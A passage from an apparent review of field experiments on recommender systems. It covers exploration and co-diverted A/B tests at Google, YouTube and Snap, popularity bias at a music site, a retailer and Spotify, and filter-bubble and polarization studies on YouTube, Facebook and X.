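Symbiosis bias matters a great deal for exploration, which mainly produces information that both arms can use. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that exploration often looks neutral or even harmful in ordinary tests. Users see more uncertain recommendations immediately, while the benefits take months to appear and also reach the other arm through the shared corpus.

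Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Online Matching*, separately measured the losses and gains from exploration on YouTube. Their system used 2% of traffic to explore recent uploads and offered the best ones to the remaining users. Satisfied engagement fell by 0.19% in the exploring traffic and rose by 0.15% among users who received the results. If all the remaining users gained that much, the total gain would be almost 40 times the total loss. A test of only the exploring traffic would have shown that the system reduced satisfied engagement.

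Su and colleagues ran a co-diverted test, which splits both users and videos between arms, on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. One arm used the existing recommender, and the other reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Each arm's share of the corpus matched its share of users, because 5% of users exploring the whole corpus would hardly change it. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it had to compete normally. The researchers counted how many videos passed various thresholds after that point.

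| Further positive interactions | Time allowed | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase stayed at about 50% for thresholds up to 10 million interactions. It should have faded at the higher thresholds if the reserved slots had mostly promoted mediocre videos, so the old recommender had been missing potential hits as well as videos for small audiences.

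The gap in the seven-day counts kept widening during the test. Su and colleagues found that creators in the exploration arm produced more videos that later found an audience. In an earlier Google test, described in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), reserving a slot for new content also led to more uploads, with a rising trend over the month.

Ordinary A/B tests can easily miss how creators respond to a new recommender. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that small tests often favour the existing recommender because users and creators have already adapted to it, and it has already shaped which content is popular. A creator who would gain 1,000 viewers from a full launch might gain only ten from a test on 1% of users, and would probably not notice. A co-diverted test puts all of a creator's videos in one arm, so the creator experiences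 the change more fully.

A larger number of successful videos does not necessarily make users happier, since people have limited time and the new hits must have taken some attention from other videos. So Su and colleagues ran a four-week experiment in which they randomly hid part of the corpus from some users. Each user lost a different set of videos, so no video disappeared for everyone. The system retrieved extra candidates to make up for the hidden ones. To hide 20%, for example, it would retrieve 125 candidates for every 100 it needed. The number of satisfied daily users, which the platform estimates with a model of survey answers, fell roughly in proportion to the share of videos hidden, and the loss grew over time.

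This is good evidence that a smaller corpus makes users less satisfied. It is weaker evidence that the extra videos found by exploration make them more satisfied, because the researchers removed videos at random, including established favourites. They also warn that the benefit may level off once the corpus is large enough.

A data-diverted test provides more direct evidence that exploration produces better training data. Su and colleagues trained one model on logs from an exploring system and another on logs from the usual system, then used both in the same non-exploring recommender, so any difference must have come from the training data. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploration data, and its advantage grew over three months.

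Some kinds of exploration do well even in an ordinary test. In another experiment by Su and colleagues, the ranker used a form of Thompson sampling, and the number of satisfied daily users rose in a six-week test on 0.3% of traffic per arm. In a separate co-diverted test, the number of videos passing the seven-day thresholds rose by only 5 to 6%, far less than with reserved slots.

### The price of a separate market

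Su and colleagues kept users and videos in proportion so that their results would match those of a full launch. But a user with access to 5% of the videos still has far fewer to choose from. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a smaller selection on a large video platform at Snap, using the same recommender in every arm of the test. One arm gave 10% of viewers access to 70% of creators, and another gave a different 10% access to 10% of creators. In the arm with fewer creators, viewing time on new and little-watched videos was 12.3% lower, and viewers completed 19.0% fewer of them. In a smaller arm, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but such tests are usually meant to study new videos.

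Shen and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which a viewer's enjoyment depends on the best match available. If exceptionally good matches are rare but very valuable, keeping a fraction p of the videos reduces the expected quality of the best match by

1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that exceptional matches matter more. The viewing-time result implies an α of about 15. Keeping the loss below 5% would then require 47% of all users and creators in each arm, which leaves room for only one such test at a time. For completed videos, α is about 9 and each arm would need 62%, which is impossible with two arms.

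In this version of the model, the loss does not shrink as the platform grows. Under other assumptions about match quality, the loss would be smaller on larger platforms, and the data are not enough to tell which assumptions are right. The formula also underestimated the loss in the smallest arm, where it predicted a 21.3% fall in viewing time.

Both arms of a real A/B test would suffer this loss, so much of it would cancel out in the comparison, but the result would still apply to a platform with a poorer selection of videos. At Snap, new videos from creators in the 10% and 2% arms received 32.1% and 46.3% less viewing time than those from creators with access to a larger audience, and these creators submitted 2.4% and 3.6% fewer videos. As in Hu and colleagues' experiment with small creators, output changed far less than exposure.

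### When the ordinary test picks the right winner

A platform that only wants to choose the better recommender may not need to know the exact size of an effect. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses when a test with shared data identifies the better one. In the paper's model, two recommenders repeatedly choose from a fixed set of items and learn from each other's results. The paper measures *regret*, the reward a recommender loses by not always showing the best item.

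A greedy recommender always shows the item with the best average so far. On its own it can get stuck on the wrong item, like the ranker in the example of the two equal videos, and its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations. If it shares data with a recommender that explores, it learns which item is best without exploring itself. Its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring recommender's regret keeps growing. The test therefore favours the greedy recommender, which would do worse if the platform gave it to everyone.

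Tests can also compare two recommenders that both explore enough to learn on their own, where the worse one explores too much. The extra exploration still hurts that recommender's results when the two share data, so the test picks the right winner on average. A platform that wants to reduce excessive exploration can therefore trust an ordinary test more than a platform considering exploration for the first time can. The Google platform was considering it for the first time, which helps explain why ordinary tests undervalued exploration there.

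A platform may not know in advance which case it is in, so Li and colleagues propose a warning sign. Platforms often launch a new recommender by raising its share of traffic in steps. If the average result across all users falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the winner may depend on the other recommender's data. In the viewing-time example, the old recommender wins the ordinary test by 13 minutes to 12, and the overall average is 12.5. Giving the old recommender all the traffic lowers that average to 12.

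The warning may come late, because a greedy recommender can look good until very few users are left to explore for it. The overall average can also change with the season between steps. The model leaves out changes in users' tastes and in what creators make, so a test that picks the right recommender in the model could still pick the wrong one on a real platform.

### Who can run these tests

Even a company that owns the whole platform may find it impractical to separate everything. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) considered co-diverted tests at Pinterest, an image-sharing site with over half a billion users, but decided against them. Pinterest would have had to divide images, videos and products consistently across its home feed, search and related items. Small corpora would also have distorted measurements of user behaviour, and the worse service they gave users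 would have limited how many tests could run at once.

Pinterest instead withholds all content created after a certain date from one group of users. The other group can see new content but loses an equal number of items chosen at random. In North America, the gain in successful sessions from new content was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024, and elsewhere it was 49% larger. Pinterest improved its exploration over this period, but the new content may also have improved. The number of successful content providers rose by 99% in the same year, but there was no control group for this measurement.

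In a *switchback* test, a platform gives everyone the old recommender for a while and then gives everyone the new one, so it doesn't have to divide its corpus. But as Li and colleagues point out, a user may see a product under one recommender and buy it under the other, and demand changes over time whichever recommender is running.

An operator can separate two feedback loops that run at the same time only if it can assign each user to one of them, track which recommender produced each record, and control which items each user sees. Outside researchers rarely have this control. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could rearrange Google's results with their browser extension, but they could not make Google train a separate ranker on their participants' clicks or confine any website to one arm of the experiment.

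## Popularity bias measured on real platforms

Most of the simulations described earlier predict that recommenders concentrate demand on items that are already popular. Researchers have tested this with real people on a specially built music site, at a large retailer and on Spotify. The results differ, partly because the studies compared recommenders with different alternatives. A recommender can also increase the variety of what each person buys while reducing the variety of purchases across all customers.

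### Individual and collective variety

The simplest measure of concentration is the top item's share of sales, or the share of the top ten. It is easy to understand, but it misses changes further down the ranking. The Gini coefficient, which the earlier simulations also used, takes every item into account. If item i has xᵢ sales, there are n items and the average is x̄, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

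This is half the average gap between two items' sales, divided by average sales, so it is 0 if all items sell equally well.

Suppose ten users each buy a different item. A recommender then suggests the same hit to everyone, and each user buys it in addition to their usual item.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Different items per user | 1 | 2 |
| Overlap between two users (items in common / items either bought) | 0 | 1/3 |
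| Best seller's share of sales | 10% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient of the 11 items | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Total sales of the other ten items | 10 | 10 |

Each user has more variety than before, but half of all sales now go to one item. The other ten items sell as many copies as they did, although their combined share has halved. If the recommender stops suggesting the hit and users go back to their own items, individual variety falls and collective variety rises. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted that recommenders could lead each person to new products but everyone to the same ones.

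Gini coefficients from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on which items the researchers count. Suppose a shop stocks 11 items, ten of which each make up 10% of sales while the other never sells. If one of the ten then rises to 50% of sales and every other item gets 5%, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.09 to 0.41. If the shop also stocks 89 items that nobody buys, the same change moves the coefficient only from 0.90 to 0.935, while the best seller's share still rises from 10% to 50%.

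### A music market with eight histories

On a real platform, nobody can rerun history to see whether a hit would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a music site to test this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Visitors could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands, and 14,341 people took part across two experiments. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to choose without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The others each entered one of eight "worlds", where download counts started at zero and visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

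Songs appeared in random order in the first experiment, while in the second, each world listed its most downloaded songs first. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports the resulting Gini coefficients.

| What visitors saw | Gini coefficient of downloads |
|---|---|
| No download counts (second experiment) | 0.19 |
| Download counts, random order (first experiment) | 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds |
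| Download counts, most downloaded first (second experiment) | 0.45 to 0.56 across the eight worlds |

Even the 0.19 probably overstates how much the songs differed in appeal. It comes from groups of about 700 visitors, who made roughly 22 downloads per song. With so few downloads, 48 equally appealing songs would have a coefficient of about 0.12 by chance.

Because each experiment assigned participants at random, its results show that popularity information made success more unequal. The effect of sorting is less certain, because the two experiments ran one after the other and attracted different people. Women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. But Salganik and Watts then ran a third experiment, with a sorted list and an older, more international group of 2,930 people, and inequality was similar to that in the second. This suggests that the layout mattered more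 than the audience. Visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the currently most popular song when songs were in random order, and almost a 50% chance when the list was sorted.

Luck decided much of a song's success. Its share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs this group liked best rarely did badly elsewhere and its least favourite songs rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Averaging over many worlds gave a much clearer picture of listeners' taste, and the songs' average ranks in the first two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. A real platform has only one world, so its managers can't average out the luck this way.

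*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, showed visitors the songs' true popularity ranking in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

This market had a complete feedback loop: downloads changed the display, and the display changed later downloads. The loop made success more unequal, but Salganik and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient became relatively stable as more visitors arrived. This is probably because less popular songs never lost all their exposure. Even with a sorted list, each visitor had about a 5% chance of listening to any given song in the middle of the ranking. But the site had no new songs and no personal recommendations, and people could take part only once, so the experiment could not show how tastes change over years.

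### Better items, copying and amplification

A hit may dominate a platform because most people independently prefer it, because they copy one another, or because the system shows it more often. Total views or plays alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Measuring independent preference requires people who choose without seeing popularity information or a ranking that favours items that are already popular, such as the group that saw no download counts. Researchers can measure copying by showing the counts but keeping the songs in random order, as in the first experiment. The second experiment ranked popular songs higher but also displayed the counts, so some of the extra concentration may have come from visitors noticing the numbers more easily.

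A sorted list with hidden counts would isolate amplification. The browser-extension experiment on Google came close. It reordered search results without telling people what others had clicked, and clicks largely followed position. A platform could run a similar test by giving random groups different rankings while keeping likes and view counts the same for everyone. It would also need to keep the groups' data apart, as in a data-diverted test.

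### A retailer with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's top five retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly divided 1,138,238 users into three groups. One group saw no recommendations, another saw a panel of products headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", and the third saw a similar panel based on purchases.

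Both recommenders made views and purchases more concentrated. The one based on purchases had a stronger effect, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pet products but leaving it at 0.74 for clothing. The researchers compared groups of equal size, so the larger number of people without recommendations did not distort the result. They also grouped products into subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers, and measured the share of purchases that went to the most popular ones.

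| Subcategories | Share without recommendations | Share with purchase-based recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Top quarter | 81.5% | 84.0% |

The top subcategory's share more than doubled, but the market was already so concentrated that the top quarter gained only 2.5 percentage points. Less popular subcategories also sold more than they would have without recommendations, but they lost market share because popular ones gained even more. A small supplier could therefore benefit from the recommender while losing market share.

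The variety in each shopper's purchases did not change consistently. Most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, which left little variety to measure. However, shoppers showed signs of exploring more. The average number of other subcategories that shared a buyer with each of the five most popular ones rose from 36 to 52. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that the recommender led shoppers to explore, but in similar directions.

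Random assignment shows that the panels caused the extra concentration, but not how much came from exposure and how much from copying. A heading about what other people bought also gives users a reason to buy the same things. The retailer could have separated the two effects by showing some users the same products under a neutral heading.

The experiment also tested only a weak version of the feedback loop. The system updated its recommendations every three days, but about three quarters of users saw no recommendations, so most of the new data came from people shopping without them. A full launch might have increased concentration further.

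### Personal recommendations compared with a popularity list

At Spotify, personal recommendations had the opposite effect. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a neural network chose ten podcasts based on each person's music listening. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

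The personal shelf increased podcast streams by 28.90%, mainly because more people tried a podcast. Among those who did, the average listener's podcasts were 11.51% less varied across categories such as comedy and true crime than in the other group. Part of that gap reflects differences in who started listening, but Holtz and colleagues also estimated that variety fell among people who would have tried podcasts with either shelf. Listeners also became less alike in what they played, and listening was spread more evenly across the top 1,000 podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

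Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Lee and Hosanagar because the two studies used different algorithms, settings and measures of variety. The choice of measure can't explain the difference in collective variety, since the Gini coefficient also fell at Spotify. The comparison group is a more likely explanation. The retailer compared recommendations with an empty space, while Spotify compared them with a list of popular podcasts, which would itself concentrate listening. A personal recommender could easily produce more concentration than no recommendations and less than a popularity list.

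The Spotify experiment provides little evidence about runaway loops, because the researchers fixed the recommendations in advance and the shelf disappeared once a user played or followed a podcast. Its effects also faded quickly after the two weeks, although Spotify was changing how prominently it displayed podcasts at the time.

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, examined ordinary listening by more than 100 million users. They mapped songs so that those that often shared a playlist were close together, then measured how tightly each user's songs clustered. By this measure, someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant has more varied taste than someone who plays two Beatles songs. For the vast majority of users, the music that algorithms or editors chose was less varied than the music users chose themselves.

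This was not an experiment, and people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. It also does not measure concentration across the market. A listener who plays only obscure jazz has little individual variety but shifts listening away from the hits.

The study does suggest a commercial reason to avoid narrow recommendations. Among the most active users of the free service, those with the most varied taste became paying subscribers at a rate 38 percentage points above the overall average, while the rate for those with the narrowest taste was 3 points above it. But people who love music may explore more and be more willing to pay, so Anderson and colleagues do not claim that variety causes people to subscribe.

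### Correcting popularity bias in live systems

A platform can correct popularity bias by ranking popular items lower than its predictions suggest, or by reserving some exposure for less popular ones. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* reviewed research up to August 2025 on correcting biases, and included only methods tested with live users or repeated retraining. Only 24 of the 347 papers it screened qualified. More than half of these measured only performance, often by click-through rate, and fewer than a third measured both performance and fairness. Tests with live users were especially likely to focus on performance. A company can therefore show that a correction did not reduce clicks without showing that it spread exposure more widely.

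The review also cites simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed after more rounds of retraining. Most research would not detect such failures, since 115 of the 127 studies in an earlier survey of popularity bias used offline tests that never updated the model.

In the YouTube and small-creator experiments described earlier, giving exposure to new or little-known videos immediately reduced engagement or watching time by well under 1%. The loss from correcting popularity bias depends on the share of showings a platform moves to less popular items. If it moves 5% of showings to items that people click 20% less often, it loses 1% of its clicks. If it moves half, it loses 10%.

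A platform can reduce concentration without reducing engagement. Spotify's personal shelf lowered concentration and greatly increased listening, because the alternative was a popularity list that ignored musical taste. Correcting popularity bias is likely to reduce engagement more when the existing recommender already matches people well and the platform promotes less popular items regardless of who might like them.

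### What keeps concentration in check

The retailer's results support the prediction that recommenders can favour popular items, but none of these experiments found the unlimited growth that the simplest runaway models predict. The music market levelled off, and the trials at the retailer and Spotify were too short, and their feedback loops too weak, to reveal slow runaway growth.

*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) covers a longer period and examines how people's listening changed after they started using Spotify. They listened to a wider range of music, which by itself makes two people more likely to have something in common. After adjustment for this, users became less similar to each other, and the difference grew over time. This is evidence against the idea that streaming inevitably makes everyone listen to the same things. But joining Spotify gives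 people a huge catalogue as well as a recommender, so the result does not isolate the effect of recommendations.

New items can draw attention away from old hits, but a recommender based on purchases can't learn who would like a product until someone has bought it.

Search gives users another way to find new items, and Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that people choose more varied music when they choose for themselves. But search is not completely separate from recommendations. In the podcast experiment, the personal shelf also increased streams from other parts of the app by 10.47%, and individual users' streams there were 3.31% less varied.

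Human editors can introduce millions of people to an unknown artist or give a famous one more exposure. Anderson and colleagues found that users whose listening became more varied over a year relied less on both editors' playlists and algorithmic radio. That finding is about the variety of each person's listening, so editors may still have made the market as a whole less concentrated.

The evidence is strongest for exploration, because Google's trial of reserved slots showed directly that exploration can turn more new and little-watched videos into hits.

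## Filter bubbles: what field experiments found

The experiments on music, shopping and podcasts measured what people consumed. Political recommendations also raise the question of whether they change what people believe. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser argued that personalized services surround people with material that fits their existing interests and views. The book's subtitle, *How the New Personalized Web Is Changing What We Read and How We Think*, combines a claim about exposure with a claim about attitudes. Personalization could change what people read without changing how they think, which is why the earlier models separated filter bubbles from echo chambers.

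Other critics added that the effects grow over time. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that YouTube seemed to "constantly up the stakes", so that someone who watched videos about jogging would soon get videos about ultramarathons. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "rabbit hole" and treats it separately from the filter bubble. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the suspected cause as a feedback loop in which users click on posts that match their politics and are then shown more of them.

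Researchers can test whether recommendations narrow what people see, whether a changed feed changes attitudes, and whether any effect keeps growing. Many who study attitudes measure *affective polarization*, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. They often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### What people see

A conservative who watches mostly conservative videos might choose the same videos without any recommender. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separated the recommender's influence from users' own preferences by using automated YouTube accounts that copied real people. The study used 125 viewing histories from a large panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right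 videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three only followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random sidebar video, and the third chose a random homepage video.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and larger for people who watched a lot of far-right material. For the bot that always took the top sidebar video, each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so 30 more would widen it by roughly one standard deviation of partisanship (0.08). The bots' viewing also did not become steadily more extreme over the 60 videos, as it would in a rabbit hole.

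In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist user watched. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for bots with a longer far-right history, and it still showed a few far-right recommendations after 90 centrist videos.

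These results show that YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than partisan viewers' own choices, but not that the recommendations were balanced. If a viewer chooses far-right videos 80% of the time and the recommender offers them 50% of the time, the recommender counts as moderating by this measure, even though most viewers would find its selection extreme. Viewers' own choices may also partly reflect years of earlier recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran the bots in 2023, after YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the experiment can't show what the recommender did before those changes. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

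Another way to measure narrowing is to compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the usual algorithm had narrowed their feeds to some extent. But on both platforms, the chronological feed also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

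On the social network X, the algorithmic feed showed Democrats slightly more material from the other side than the chronological feed did, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Among posts by political activists, however, the algorithm favoured each user's own side.

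A feed can also be narrow because it contains hardly any news. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, studied 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month. For two weeks, a browser extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab on some participants' computers. YouTube then recommended more news to these participants, and they watched more of it. Their recommendations and viewing also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives, and this change lasted after the extension stopped. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, which had no detectable effect on what they watched. Recommendations influenced viewing more strongly than viewing influenced later recommendations.

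Together, these experiments partly support Pariser's claim about exposure. Recommenders clearly change what people see, but the direction of the change depends on the platform, the user and the comparison.

### What people think

The extra news in Yu and colleagues' experiment did not change participants' political attitudes, their participation in politics or the accuracy of their beliefs. Guess and colleagues found much the same with a larger sample of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Those who switched to the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the two parties had not changed significantly.

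A chronological feed is an indirect test of the filter bubble, because it changes many things at once. In another experiment from the same collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms, researchers specifically reduced how much Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources. That did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. This result is stronger evidence against Pariser's second claim, since a filter bubble is supposed to consist of like-minded material.

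Liu and colleagues tested the claim on a website they built to resemble YouTube. In three of their four experiments, participants first answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched up to five real YouTube videos on the same issue, choosing each video after the first from four recommendations. A random half of participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that opposed it, while the rest got three that agreed and one that opposed it. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

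The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 points among conservatives, but attitudes hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

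The effects may have been small partly because the two versions were not very different. With four choices per person, an increase of 6 points amounts to about a quarter of one video, and an increase of 12 points to about half a video. Such a small change in viewing would be unlikely to transform anyone's politics. The fourth experiment partly addresses this objection, because it gave people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on attitudes than sequences that stayed at the same level. Moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect persuasion.

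Garcia (2023), commenting on the Meta experiments in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that they exposed the limits of trying to depolarize people by changing their feeds. Later work suggests that these limits depend on which posts the change affects. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile political content from either side. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw on X.

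The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants who used X in a desktop browser. After three days without changes, a browser extension reordered some participants' feeds for seven days. In one trial, it moved the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a separate trial, it added about 11 such posts a day. The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States.

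Random assignment makes it likely that the reordering caused the changes, and three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The size of the changes is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. The experiment also shows what a ranking algorithm can do to feelings about the other party, not what X's own algorithm had done. And it isn't a direct test of the filter bubble, because how hostile a feed is and how one-sided it is can vary separately.

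### Switching an algorithm on and off

Most experiments with real feeds changed or removed the algorithmic feed of people who already used one. Gauthier and colleagues could also study people who started using one, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow. Before the experiment, 76% of their 4,965 American participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some people switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they had.

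The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
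| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. A shortage of participants can't explain the null results for switching off, because about 3,800 people started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one. The estimates for switching on are less precise; the effect on views of Zelensky, for example, could be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. On the Trump question alone, the margins of error are wide enough that switching off might have undone the effect of switching on. That is harder to believe for policy priorities, which moved slightly in the same direction after switching off as they did after switching on.

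The algorithm seems to have changed opinions on current issues, but neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. The changes were concentrated among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party identity and feelings about the parties are too firmly established to shift within weeks, although the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that feelings can shift a little in that time.

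The asymmetry probably arose because people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced to them. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organizations. Some people who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists whose posts it had shown them, so those accounts appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

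When someone who has used the algorithm for years switches it off, the chronological feed shows posts from every account they follow, including those they discovered through the algorithm. They therefore see a different selection of posts, but from many of the same accounts. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed. Gauthier and colleagues note that in a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook entirely did become less polarized. This fits the explanation, since deactivating an account also cuts a person off from everyone they follow there.

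Random assignment shows that the algorithm led people to follow conservative accounts, but the researchers did not separately test whether following those accounts kept opinions from changing back. Opinions may have lasted simply because people remembered arguments they no longer heard. The researchers also did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Participants had chosen their own starting feed, and those who chose the chronological one were slightly older and more educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who reject the default setting may differ in other ways, such as how much they want to control what they see.

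If the explanation is right, an experiment that removes an algorithm does not measure the effect the algorithm had while it was running. Suppose a feed once moved a group's average opinion from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, and the accounts that people followed during that time now keep it there. Researchers then switch the algorithm off for a random half of the group. After three months both halves are still at 55, so the measured effect is zero, although the algorithm's total effect was 5 points. In performative prediction, such a world is said to have memory, because the algorithm's effect persists after the algorithm is removed.

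### What a null result leaves open

For the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds, as Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* explains, so every participant was already a user. Guess and colleagues provide good evidence that switching to a chronological feed would not have changed attitudes much within three months, but much weaker evidence about how the feeds had affected the same people over the previous decade.

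Short experiments can also miss large effects on a few people. If one user in a hundred became 20 degrees colder towards the other party and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.2 degrees. The margin of error in Piccardi and colleagues' trial was about ten times that. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out that a small group is highly susceptible, and they had difficulty recruiting enough people even for the experiments they ran.

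Comparing the two halves of an experiment leaves out effects that reach both. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and people who have switched the algorithm off will still encounter them on television or in conversation. An ordinary A/B test also leaves out benefits that both recommenders share.

These gaps are not evidence that a large effect exists. In the example with opinions at 55, the experiment would also have measured zero if the algorithm had never influenced anyone, so the result doesn't favour either explanation. Showing a large hidden effect would take other evidence, and the available evidence on growth over time mostly points against one.

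The longest and most relevant of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts for most of the 9,386 participants, for example by promoting posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Their effect on the full index of affective polarization was only about 0.03 standard deviations, and they had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

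Stray and colleagues found about the same size of effect after six months as Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. If the one-week effect had repeated every week, feelings would have moved by more than 50 degrees in six months. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different algorithms and slightly different measures, and many of Stray and colleagues' participants did not complete the final survey. The extension also could not change what people saw in mobile apps, which may have kept the effect small. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a loop whose effects steadily accumulate. Stray and colleagues suspect that users had already finished adjusting to the new feeds, because people seem to adjust to platform changes over about three months.

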